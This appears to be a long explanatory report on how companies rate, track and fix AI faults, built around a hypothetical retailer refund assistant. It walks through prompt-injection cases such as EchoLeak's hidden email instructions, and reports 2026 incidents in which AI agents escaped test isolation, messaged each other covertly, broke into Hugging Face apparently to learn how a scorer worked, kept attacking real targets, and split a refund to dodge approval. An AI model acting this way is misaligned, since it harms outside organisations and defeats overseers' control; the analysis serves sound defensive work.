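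The researcher can help by sending the exact email, the number of attempts (including failures) and the time of each one. The retailer can then find the order data, the model version and the settings in its own logs. Microsoft asks for a conversation ID with each Copilot report, which should help its staff find the original exchange. It also requires the fault to be reproducible on the latest version of the product. The model may have changed since the researcher's test, and the success rate with it.

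### What the standard severity score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, owns it. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage would follow. In version 3.1, which companies still use alongside the newer 4.0, ease of exploitation depends on whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do anything. Damage means the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions remain correct) and availability.

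The refund attack works over the internet and requires no account and no action from staff. If the assessor rates the damage to integrity as low because ordinary code caps each refund, the score is 5.3. If success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, the assessor can set the attack's complexity to high, which lowers the score to 3.7. The complexity field has only two settings, low and high, so an attack that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in 500 attempts.

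Version 4.0 comes slightly closer to measuring reliability by adding a field called "attack requirements", which covers attacks that may need several attempts to succeed. This field also has only two settings, which is usually enough for ordinary software because an attacker who can keep trying will often succeed eventually. The retailer needs more detail because its expected loss depends directly on the success rate.

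Security teams also use a score that is a probability, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a catalogued flaw within the next 30 days. EPSS could help a company decide which flaw to repair first, but it does not measure how often an attempted attack works. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that CVSS omits whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how important the affected system is. CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair requirements for US federal agencies with a decision method that considers such factors.

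CVSS is even less suited to rating harmful output. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice but exposes no data and changes no records, the damage fields don't measure the harm. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but that safety findings need criteria specific to each customer.

### How AI developers rate faults

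Microsoft has had separate guidance for AI faults since Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's rules for ordinary vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a classification that it has since revised.

Microsoft's current severity table rates prompt injection mainly by its consequences. The fault is "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops to "important". An injection that only influences the model's output has no severity rating. Harmful content has no severity rating either, but Microsoft classifies it as "in scope" or "out of scope" for investigation.

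Other attacks try to extract secrets through a model's answers, and Microsoft rates these by how sensitive the secret is. It rates copying a confidential model as critical and discovering that a confidential record was in the training data as moderate. Such an attack counts only if it reaches a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", though Microsoft gives no figure. Microsoft sets no equivalent condition for prompt injection, but says it also considers ease of exploitation.

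This classification is quick to use because a reviewer can often tell from the product's design what an injection could reach. The retailer could write a similar scale for refunds and customer data. The retailer would still need to record the success rate separately, since a rating based on consequences is the same whether an injection works 2% or 90% of the time.

Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. It rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn it. The effort criterion partly reflects how often the jailbreak works. According to Resilient Cyber, a technique that works on the first or second attempt scores higher than one that needs many retries.

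A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. It would have rated as severe then, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would rate zero. Staff can raise the calculated level, for instance when an unreliable technique produces one exceptionally dangerous result, but they cannot lower it.

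The draft is about what a model can do for an attacker, so it would be little help with the refund assistant. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which has reached version 0.8. (The article's author is a founding member of that project.)

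*CORTEX* (2025) goes further and proposes a risk score that multiplies likelihood by impact, adds regulatory, technical and contextual factors, and uses simulation to account for rare but severe losses. The success rate can inform the likelihood estimate. The score is only as good as that estimate, though, and many companies haven't tested their systems enough to make one.

The retailer doesn't need a combined score. Suppose its testers reproduce the researcher's attack six times in 300 attempts. They could record that the retailer can lose at most $50 per refund, that the attack succeeds 2% of the time (with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%), and that anyone can send the email. The risk owner can decide more easily from these facts than from a score of 3.7.

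### Whether model faults should have public identifiers

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw a unique number. A company can use the number to check whether it runs an affected product and whether a fix exists.

This can work well for AI features. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, reproduces the CVE record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, the first from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so a customer can see which upgrade contains the fix. The record also puts the flaw in a weakness class specific to prompt injection, which MITRE added to its catalogue of software weaknesses in 2024.

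A fault in a model's behaviour is harder to catalogue because many products may use the same model, the supplier may change it without giving it a new version number, and an update may make the fault rarer without removing it. Researchers have nonetheless argued for identifiers since at least 2020. That year, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues imagined assigning CVE numbers to flaws in machine learning algorithms and trained models, and worked through the effects from discovery to response. They found that identifiers could improve communication between the researchers who find such flaws and the people who run the affected systems.

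Siva Kumar and colleagues also wanted researchers to register these vulnerabilities so that manufacturers would be warned, but said it was unclear how to score them. Lai and Spring, writing for CISA, later repeated the call for identifiers. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, argues that without identifiers, vulnerabilities take longer to fix after they are discovered.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider reporting system, with standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company the flaw may affect. Such a system could include faults that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, so the CVE catalogue would not have to expand to cover them.

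The CVE programme set up an AI working group in August 2024. Minutes from the CVE Board describe the group's draft playbook on when a flaw in an AI product should get a CVE number, which covers prompt injection among other subjects. The group found that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves. This supports numbering flaws in products such as GitLab but doesn't settle the harder question of when to number flaws in models.

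The changes proposed in 2026 mostly concern who takes part in the CVE Program. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that AI companies could become official vulnerability reporters. The program's draft guidance for frontier AI researchers appears to concern flaws that AI tools find in other software, and advises against assigning CVE numbers to flaws with no meaningful relevance to real-world security. Under the program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, the Board must approve any change to the assignment rules. None of these proposals settles whether a jailbreak or a model's error rate should qualify for a CVE number.

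The catalogue's size is a practical reason to issue identifiers sparingly. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told the same CVE conference that he expected 70,135 new entries in 2026, about 46% more than in 2025. If every rewording of a jailbreak received its own number, security teams would have many more entries to read and often no fix to install. An identifier is most useful when customers can use it to find out which product is affected and what they can do about it.

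### Four kinds of fix

The retailer could respond to the refund attack in four ways, which involve different people and have different effects.

| Fix | Who can make it | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | The retailer's developers | Removes a flaw in the software around the model | Doesn't change how the model interprets text |
| Filter | The retailer's developers or the model's supplier | Blocks many known attacks before they reach the model or take effect | Misses some attacks and blocks some honest messages |
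| Retraining | The model's supplier | Makes the model less likely to fail | May change other behaviour |
| Narrower permission | The product's owner decides and developers build it | Limits the damage when the model fails | Makes the assistant less useful |

The most familiar option is a code change. If the refund tool lacked one of the account checks from the design review, developers could add the check and a tester could confirm that it works. Even with the check in place, the model might still approve refunds that it should refuse.

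A filter is often the quickest response to an attack. After Amazon researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a better filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, independently confirmed the figure. The figure covers only that technique, so we can infer little from it about what a different attack could do.

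Stricter filters also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, and Resilient Cyber's author triggered one while researching the article about jailbreaks. At the retailer, a strict filter might hold back a complaint that included the words "approve my refund". Someone would have to read those emails, and the retailer should consider that extra work when deciding how strict to make the filter.

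Filters also have a theoretical limit. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how often a good filter will fail in practice, so testing is still worthwhile.

Only the supplier can retrain the underlying model that the retailer rents, although some suppliers let customers adjust a model with their own examples. The retailer can report the fault, ask when a new version will be available, or switch to another supplier and test its model. Siva Kumar and colleagues said it was unclear how anyone could confirm that a repaired model performed as well as before and no longer had the same vulnerability. This is difficult partly because attacks developed against one model often work on another.

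The retailer can narrow the assistant's permissions without waiting for the supplier. For example, the retailer might reduce the automatic refund limit from $50 to $20, or send every refund to staff until a better protection is ready. The attack would succeed as often as before but cost the retailer less. The security team should make this choice with the product's owner, because customers would wait longer for their money.

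In a serious case, the company can also switch the system off. Microsoft did this in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that users had manipulated into posting offensive messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that a company may be unable to switch off models that run on customers' devices.

### Closing and publishing the report

One clean retest is not enough to close the refund report, so testers need to repeat the attack many times. They should also send honest messages to check that a new filter doesn't block too many of them. If the attack's success rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, calling the fault "fixed" would be misleading. The team could mark it as reduced and record the new rate, the risk owner who accepted it and the date of the next test.

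Security researchers normally wait until a company has repaired a flaw before they publish the details, which then do little harm to anyone who has installed the update. But a prompt injection may still work occasionally after the repair, or work on other companies' products, so publishing its exact wording gives attackers a starting point. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by giving a jailbreak the highest score for discoverability once it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

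Anthropic asks researchers who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. A researcher may manage this with three suppliers, but can't know every retailer that has built an assistant on the same model. The supplier is better placed to warn its customers. The retailer could tell its supplier first and later publish what the attack could do and which limits now apply, but not the text of the email.

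### How Microsoft handled EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and work files. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found it and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass private information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

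In June 2025, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, described it as "AI command injection" that could disclose information, and gave it a CVSS score of 9.3. The score is consistent with Microsoft's own classification, in which stealing another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything. Neither the score nor the classification depends on how often the attack worked.

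Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had not affected any customers, but it did not publish details of the fix. Aim Security's description suggests that the attack had to get past several protections, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on links and outside content. The restrictions are ordinary code, so developers can close a route by which data leaves the system, and testers can check that it stays closed.

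The broader weakness is harder to remove. Copilot is useful because it can combine outsiders' messages with a company's private files, but the model that reads both still has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Aim Security called this kind of failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use information it is allowed to read for a purpose the user never intended. The CVE record covers Microsoft's fix for one such attack. In February 2026, Microsoft opened a month-long bounty programme for Copilot that offered up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, presumably because it expected researchers to find more such attacks.

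## Harm without an attacker

EchoLeak needed an attacker, and most of the application security procedure assumes there is one. When the retailer's assistant misreads an honest customer's email, the usual questions about who might attack and how easily don't apply. The mistake may cost money without ever reaching the security team.

AI systems can cause harm without an attacker in at least three ways. Customers may rely on a wrong answer, a system may get worse as its inputs or its model change, and an agent may exceed its authority while working on an authorized task.

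### Wrong answers that customers rely on

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal mostly upheld Moffatt's claim and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

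The only sign of the problem was a customer's complaint. Moffatt wrote to the airline about the refund over several months and on 5 February 2023 sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The staff who handled refunds therefore had the evidence first. Even if they had passed it to an application security team, that team would have had little to record, because nobody had gained unauthorized access and no data had leaked.

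Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. The airline also noted that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

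The ruling is a limited guide for other companies. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the case may not involve a language model. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say how much testing would have been enough or what error rate a company may accept. But the reasoning about responsibility doesn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to the retailer's assistant.

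The safeguards from the design review would not help the retailer much here. The $50 cap limits the assistant's payments but doesn't restrict what it promises customers. If the assistant tells a customer that sale items can be returned for 90 days when the real limit is 30, the retailer may owe the full price of a coat. Developers could reduce this risk by having the model choose from approved policy statements instead of writing its own. But someone has to notice the wrong promises first, and the staff who answer complaints are best placed to do that.

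### Performance that declines

The assistant can also get worse when the retailer has released nothing, for example because customers start asking about a new product, a courier changes the format of its delivery notes, or the vendor updates the model. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, says that AI components change constantly while existing security controls assume they stay the same, which leaves blind spots when behaviour shifts. This is a general observation, with no measurements to support it.

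If the share of honest emails that the assistant misreads rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the retailer goes from about 20 mistakes a month to about 60. Every refund is still under the cap and passes every check in the code, so no security alert goes off. Customers wrongly denied a refund may complain, but those who receive money they weren't owed mostly won't. The finance team might notice the rise in refunds and attribute it to a faulty batch of shoes.

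To confirm the change, staff would have to check about 7,800 emails from before it and the same number from after it, by the formula used earlier for comparing two versions of a model. Counting refunds takes less work but is less sensitive. If 2,000 emails a month normally lead to a refund, chance alone will often move the total by 40 or more in either direction, so 40 extra wrong refunds would be hard to notice.

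A well-documented example of worsening behaviour comes from a model in training, not a released product. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. During the run, agents sometimes sent one another messages without permission. The overall rate of these messages stayed roughly constant, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the sharp rise in more serious cases, such as sharing data.

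OpenAI's researchers could have spotted this trend first, but they measured it only in hindsight. At a company that rents its model, data scientists are the most likely to notice a decline, if someone has asked them to keep checking after launch. Application security would probably not record it, because an issue tracker is suited to flaws found on a particular day rather than a slow rise in the error rate. The team might log the vendor's update as a software change but have no reason to connect it with the refunds.

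### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can defeat the purpose of a rule while obeying the code that enforces it. Suppose the retailer owes a customer $80 on one order, and staff must approve any refund above $50. The assistant refunds $50 on that order and $30 on another order by the same customer. Both refunds pass the checks and the customer gets the right amount, but no staff member has approved an $80 refund. The log contains two permitted payments, so the retailer may not find out until an accountant asks why the second order has a refund.

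AI developers had much more serious cases in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, without any outsider directing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

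Later that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In September, Australia's government announced that an OpenAI agent had opened files without permission on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent had been researching public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out most of the dates, taken from emails and texts that the government later tabled in parliament.

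| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents' environment | OpenAI | Irregular, a testing partner of Anthropic | OpenAI |
| When the developer first saw a sign | Late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages | 23 July, in a review of old test records | By 12 August, in a review of old records |
| Whether the affected organisation noticed | Yes, and it published the news on 16 July | No, in the two cases where Anthropic reached the organisation | No |
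| When the developer told it | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Time from break-in to warning | About 9 days | Roughly three to four months for the earliest | 83 days |
| Main source | OpenAI | Anthropic | Information Age |

### What OpenAI's security staff recorded

Security staff recorded related activity before the Hugging Face incident. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to the hacking tests, and the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a service that supplied software packages to the tests. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the weak points and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

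The team located the fault, repaired it and reported it to the supplier, which would have been a good response to an ordinary flaw. But the repair removed only one route, and the agents were still trying to get around their limits. By the next day they had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board the agents had built or understand what their communication meant. OpenAI concludes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is changing its rules on who must respond and who can stop a test.

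Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. After Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until three days later.

Outside commentators explain the failure differently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company itself concluded that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, had failed as much as security had. These accounts are compatible, because a security team that treats each alert as a separate flaw can do its job well and still miss what the model is doing. However,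 most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover that response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### Who was responsible in Anthropic's cases

Responsibility in Anthropic's cases was split between two companies. Irregular supplied the test environment, and Anthropic supplied the models and a prompt telling them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Neither company knew until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 old test runs. Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems.

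Whether the models exceeded their authority is debatable. Their task was to break into a fictional target, and the prompt put no limits on where they could look. A human penetration tester would normally get a list of the systems in scope. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says a clearer prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet.

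The models' later behaviour complicates that judgement. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the difference, since these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

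Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which avoids an argument with its partner but doesn't settle who should have checked the connection. The case also appears in a public register of AI incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in that register, attributes it to misconfigured test environments. Such a register can include harm that nobody intended, which has no obvious place in a catalogue of software flaws.

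### Who had to report the Medicare breach

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. On 1 September, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that critics faulted OpenAI for not raising the breach at that meeting. Nine days after the meeting, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for cybersecurity tips from the public.

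The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message about 35 hours after it arrived. They then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

The form of the message may have added to the delay. The email described a "security vulnerability" in the portal and how an OpenAI model had used it, much as an outside researcher would report a flaw, so Services Australia's staff started by checking the flaw. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already entered a government system, which warrants a phone call to someone senior. A procedure for reporting faults in other people's software has no separate route for reporting such an intrusion.

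OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the affected parties much earlier. It is unclear whether any law set a deadline for reporting.

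Unclear responsibility is common in ordinary security too. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2026 survey by Fastly, a cloud services company, in which 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach. Only 43% said ownership was clear, and another 43% said it was not. The survey covered breaches in general, so it is probably weak evidence about wrong answers or declining performance, where a company may not even agree that an incident has occurred.

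### What companies say they have lost

In a survey by the consultancy EY, 64% of companies that turn over more than $1 billion a year reported that AI failures had cost them over $1 million. Help Net Security took the figure from a briefing that cites the survey, published by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents. The article doesn't give the number of companies surveyed, the period covered or the definition of an AI failure, so the figure could include losses from attacks, wrong answers and projects that didn't work.

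The same briefing says that 80% of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, such as entering systems without authorisation or exposing data improperly. It also says that an agent with too much access can cause damage in ordinary operation, without an attacker. But risky behaviour doesn't always lead to loss, and the retailer can't use either figure to estimate what its own assistant is likely to cost. The retailer's refund records and complaints would be a better guide.

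### How much ordinary security work would have helped

An application security engineer could fairly object that preventing much of this harm requires no new discipline. Permissions, isolation and logging are ordinary security measures that limit damage whether or not anyone intends it. Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that agents with narrow, short-lived credentials "simply cannot access what they were never granted". At the retailer, applying the $50 limit to a customer's total refunds would stop the assistant from splitting an $80 refund across two orders.

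Anthropic's cases support this objection best. The models reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic says that checking every possible connection before the tests, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Both are familiar tasks for a security team, and neither requires understanding how a language model works.

OpenAI now uses software that reads its models' written reasoning and actions and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. This software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI refined the monitoring for its review using what it had learned from the incident, so that estimate benefits from hindsight.

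On the other hand, OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before the incident, and the agents still got out of it. OpenAI concludes that basic protections such as isolation and limited access remain vital, but that a company should never rely on any one of them. Logging also partly worked, since the alerts on 27 June and 5 July reached people who could have stopped the tests for longer, but they judged this unnecessary. More alerts would not have changed that judgement unless the staff had also understood the significance of agents leaving messages for one another.

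Little broader evidence shows which controls reduce incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford AI research lab that contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare organisations that use specific technical controls with those that rely on general governance. He favours the technical controls and co-founded a company that has published a case study on applying them.

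Permissions and isolation don't prevent wrong answers, because a chatbot needs no special access to misstate a fare rule. Logs are more useful. In Moffatt's case, the customer supplied the screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A company that keeps its assistant's replies can search them for everyone else who received the same wrong answer and measure whether mistakes are becoming more common. But a security team normally searches its logs for signs of an attack, and a confident reply that misstates the returns policy looks like normal use.

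## Proposed changes to who does what

Somebody at the retailer has to read the assistant's replies to catch one that is polite but wrong, and that may not be part of anyone's job. Security writers, consultants and regulators have proposed dividing the work on AI systems among existing teams, creating a dedicated team, mixing security and machine-learning staff, putting one executive in charge, or having independent people check the result. A company can also combine these. Little published evidence shows which arrangement works best, so a company has to judge mainly by the kinds of fault each one would catch.

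### Dividing the work among existing teams

SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that companies are wrong to organise AI security as a single job. It proposes splitting the work into four parts and assigning each to teams that already do similar work. The retailer's assistant could create work for all of these teams.

| Part of the work | Existing teams | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
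| Governance and adoption | Compliance and security policy | Approving the vendor that supplies the model |
| Agent identity and control | Identity and access management | Limiting which orders and payment functions the assistant can reach |
| AI application security | Application security | Stopping a hidden instruction from producing a refund |
| Fraud and authenticity | Fraud and security operations | Spotting an AI-generated photo of a broken parcel |

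Application security would handle prompt injection, model integrity and the outside components an AI feature depends on. A council with members from each area would assign new risks, look for gaps and refer disputes to executives, while the teams would keep doing the work.

SC Media warns against giving all the work to one team, however competent. A compliance team lacks the expertise to find flaws in applications. If application security gets all the work, the company may decide which AI tools to adopt without involving security policy staff.

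This proposal costs little because it needs no new staff. Four people meeting for an hour every two weeks would spend about 100 hours a year in total. A council could also decide in advance where each kind of fault report should go, so that a researcher's report and a customer's complaint about the same assistant don't go to people who never talk to each other.

The boundaries between the four parts are less clear in practice. The best protection against prompt injection is to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds, but SC Media assigns prompt injection to application security and an agent's permissions to the identity team. At the retailer, one team would answer for a successful attack while another controlled much of the defence. The council could settle disagreements, but a developer with a new version to release might not want to wait two weeks for its next meeting.

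None of the four parts clearly covers the case where the assistant misreads an honest email. Model integrity usually means protection against tampering, and fraud teams look for deception. SC Media also suggests that each team keep its existing measures, such as how well application security manages vulnerabilities, and these would not include the share of wrong refunds. The retailer could fill this gap by adding a data scientist and someone from customer service to the council.

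The consulting firm Deloitte also favours cooperation between departments, and says it is increasingly unrealistic to assume that one department can take full responsibility for technology risk. But only 11% of the technology leaders it surveyed identified legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to meeting their goals, so these staff could easily be left off a council. SC Media's proposal sensibly matches tasks to existing skills, but SC Media offers no results from companies that have tried it.

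### A dedicated AI security or red team

Large companies have begun to name a head of AI security, according to a survey by IANS and Artico Search reported in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026). The main benefit of creating a team under that person would be better testing, because the team would bring together skills that application security often lacks, such as designing attacks on models and estimating how often they succeed.

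*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works. Its testers imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, so they can find harm that nobody intended. They have often succeeded with simple methods, such as prompts written by hand. In one video-processing product, they exploited an outdated software component, a conventional flaw that an application security team would recognise. Microsoft has automated some of the testing, but people still have to judge results such as a chatbot's reply to someone in distress.

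Microsoft's experience shows that a specialist team can find varied faults in many products, but not how many of those faults its ordinary security testers would have found or how much harm the team prevented. Microsoft also has enough AI products to keep specialists busy all year, while the retailer has one assistant. Even with a test after every model update, the retailer might have only a few weeks of work a year for such a team. Hiring outside testers for those weeks would probably cost less than employing a permanent team.

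A separate team can also make developers less careful if they assume the specialists will catch every problem. The specialists may find a fault but have no authority to make the product team fix it. They can also act only on what they hear about. Different teams at OpenAI saw different warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and a dedicated team could have connected them only if it had heard about them.

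### Mixing security and machine-learning staff

A company can also put machine-learning specialists in application security, or security engineers in the teams that build AI features. In an article on the software news site InfoQ, Sabri Allani says security engineers need to secure data, models and agents as well as code and infrastructure. The article lists useful skills, including checking where data came from, recognising prompt injection and understanding how models drift or give false answers.

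Palo Alto Networks makes a similar case for bringing research and security functions together. In *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?*, it says traditional application testing is insufficient because models are probabilistic and can contain hidden behaviours. The company sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this. At some companies, security and AI staff work together without anyone changing teams. Pritesh Parekh, the CISO of the software company PagerDuty, told TechTarget that he works with product and machine-learning teams to protect models from tampering and watch for drift.

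Each version of the idea helps with a different stage of the work. A data scientist inside application security could choose sample sizes, calculate margins of error and stop a colleague from closing a report after ten failed attempts. A security engineer inside the product team would be present earlier, when developers are still deciding whether the assistant needs a general tool for changing orders or only one for refunds. Because the retailer rents its model and has no model-building team, this engineer would work with the developers who write the assistant's prompt and connect it to the payment system.

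Having the retailer's data scientist spend one day a week on security would cost a fifth of a salary and take that day from other projects. A full-time specialist would cost more and might lose touch with other data scientists.

The main objection is that working closely with the product team can make a security engineer less independent. An engineer who spends a year helping to build the assistant, and whose manager wants to launch it, may find it hard to say that it isn't ready. The retailer could reduce this problem by having the engineer work with the product team every day but report to the head of application security, who would decide the engineer's pay and promotion.

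There is little evidence for combining the two jobs. Some organisations in the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues had already done so, but most of the organisations interviewed still lacked the right tools. Combining the jobs is therefore unlikely to be enough without money for tools and training.

### One executive with authority to match

Even well-organised teams can have nobody in a position to accept a risk. One remedy is to name a single executive as risk owner. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (October 2026) warns that CISOs could be blamed for AI incidents they cannot prevent, and cites experts who say that CISOs' authority must match their accountability.

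The most relevant survey appears in *The AI Speed Tax* (2026) by Fastly, which sells security and web services. Most of the questions concern security incidents in general, so the results apply only indirectly to AI risk. The research agency Sapio surveyed 2,000 IT decision-makers with influence over cybersecurity. The survey ran online in the last months of 2025, according to Fastly's press release, *AI First Businesses are Paying an AI Speed Tax*, so the answers predate the AI incidents of 2026.

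Most organisations in the survey (73%) hold the CISO accountable for breaches, but fewer than half say ownership is clear. Incident management is shared more widely, with IT operations helping at 69% of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64%, according to *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by Fastly's own CISO. A CISO could therefore have to answer for an incident even though other departments controlled the affected system and much of the response.

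In the same survey, 94% of companies said they had made changes because of CISOs' growing accountability, but these changes may not help much. Fastly's *Accountability Without Control Is Breaking Security Leadership* argues that many of them, such as more documents and more legal protection, defend the organisation after an incident without making one less likely. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about being personally liable for security incidents.

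The executive doesn't have to be the CISO. Hinton reports 514 CISOs' answers about which executive is primarily accountable for AI governance. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, they most often named the CISO (26%), followed by the CIO (20%). At those between $1 billion and $10 billion, 38% named the CIO and 11% the CISO. At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI came first with 22%, followed by the CIO with 18%, and 7% named the CISO. Only 73 CISOs from the largest companies answered, so the gap between 22% and 18% is about three people.

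Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. But an executive who is accountable may only be responsible for a company-wide policy. The retailer's staff could not use such a policy to decide whether a possible loss of $2,000 a day is acceptable.

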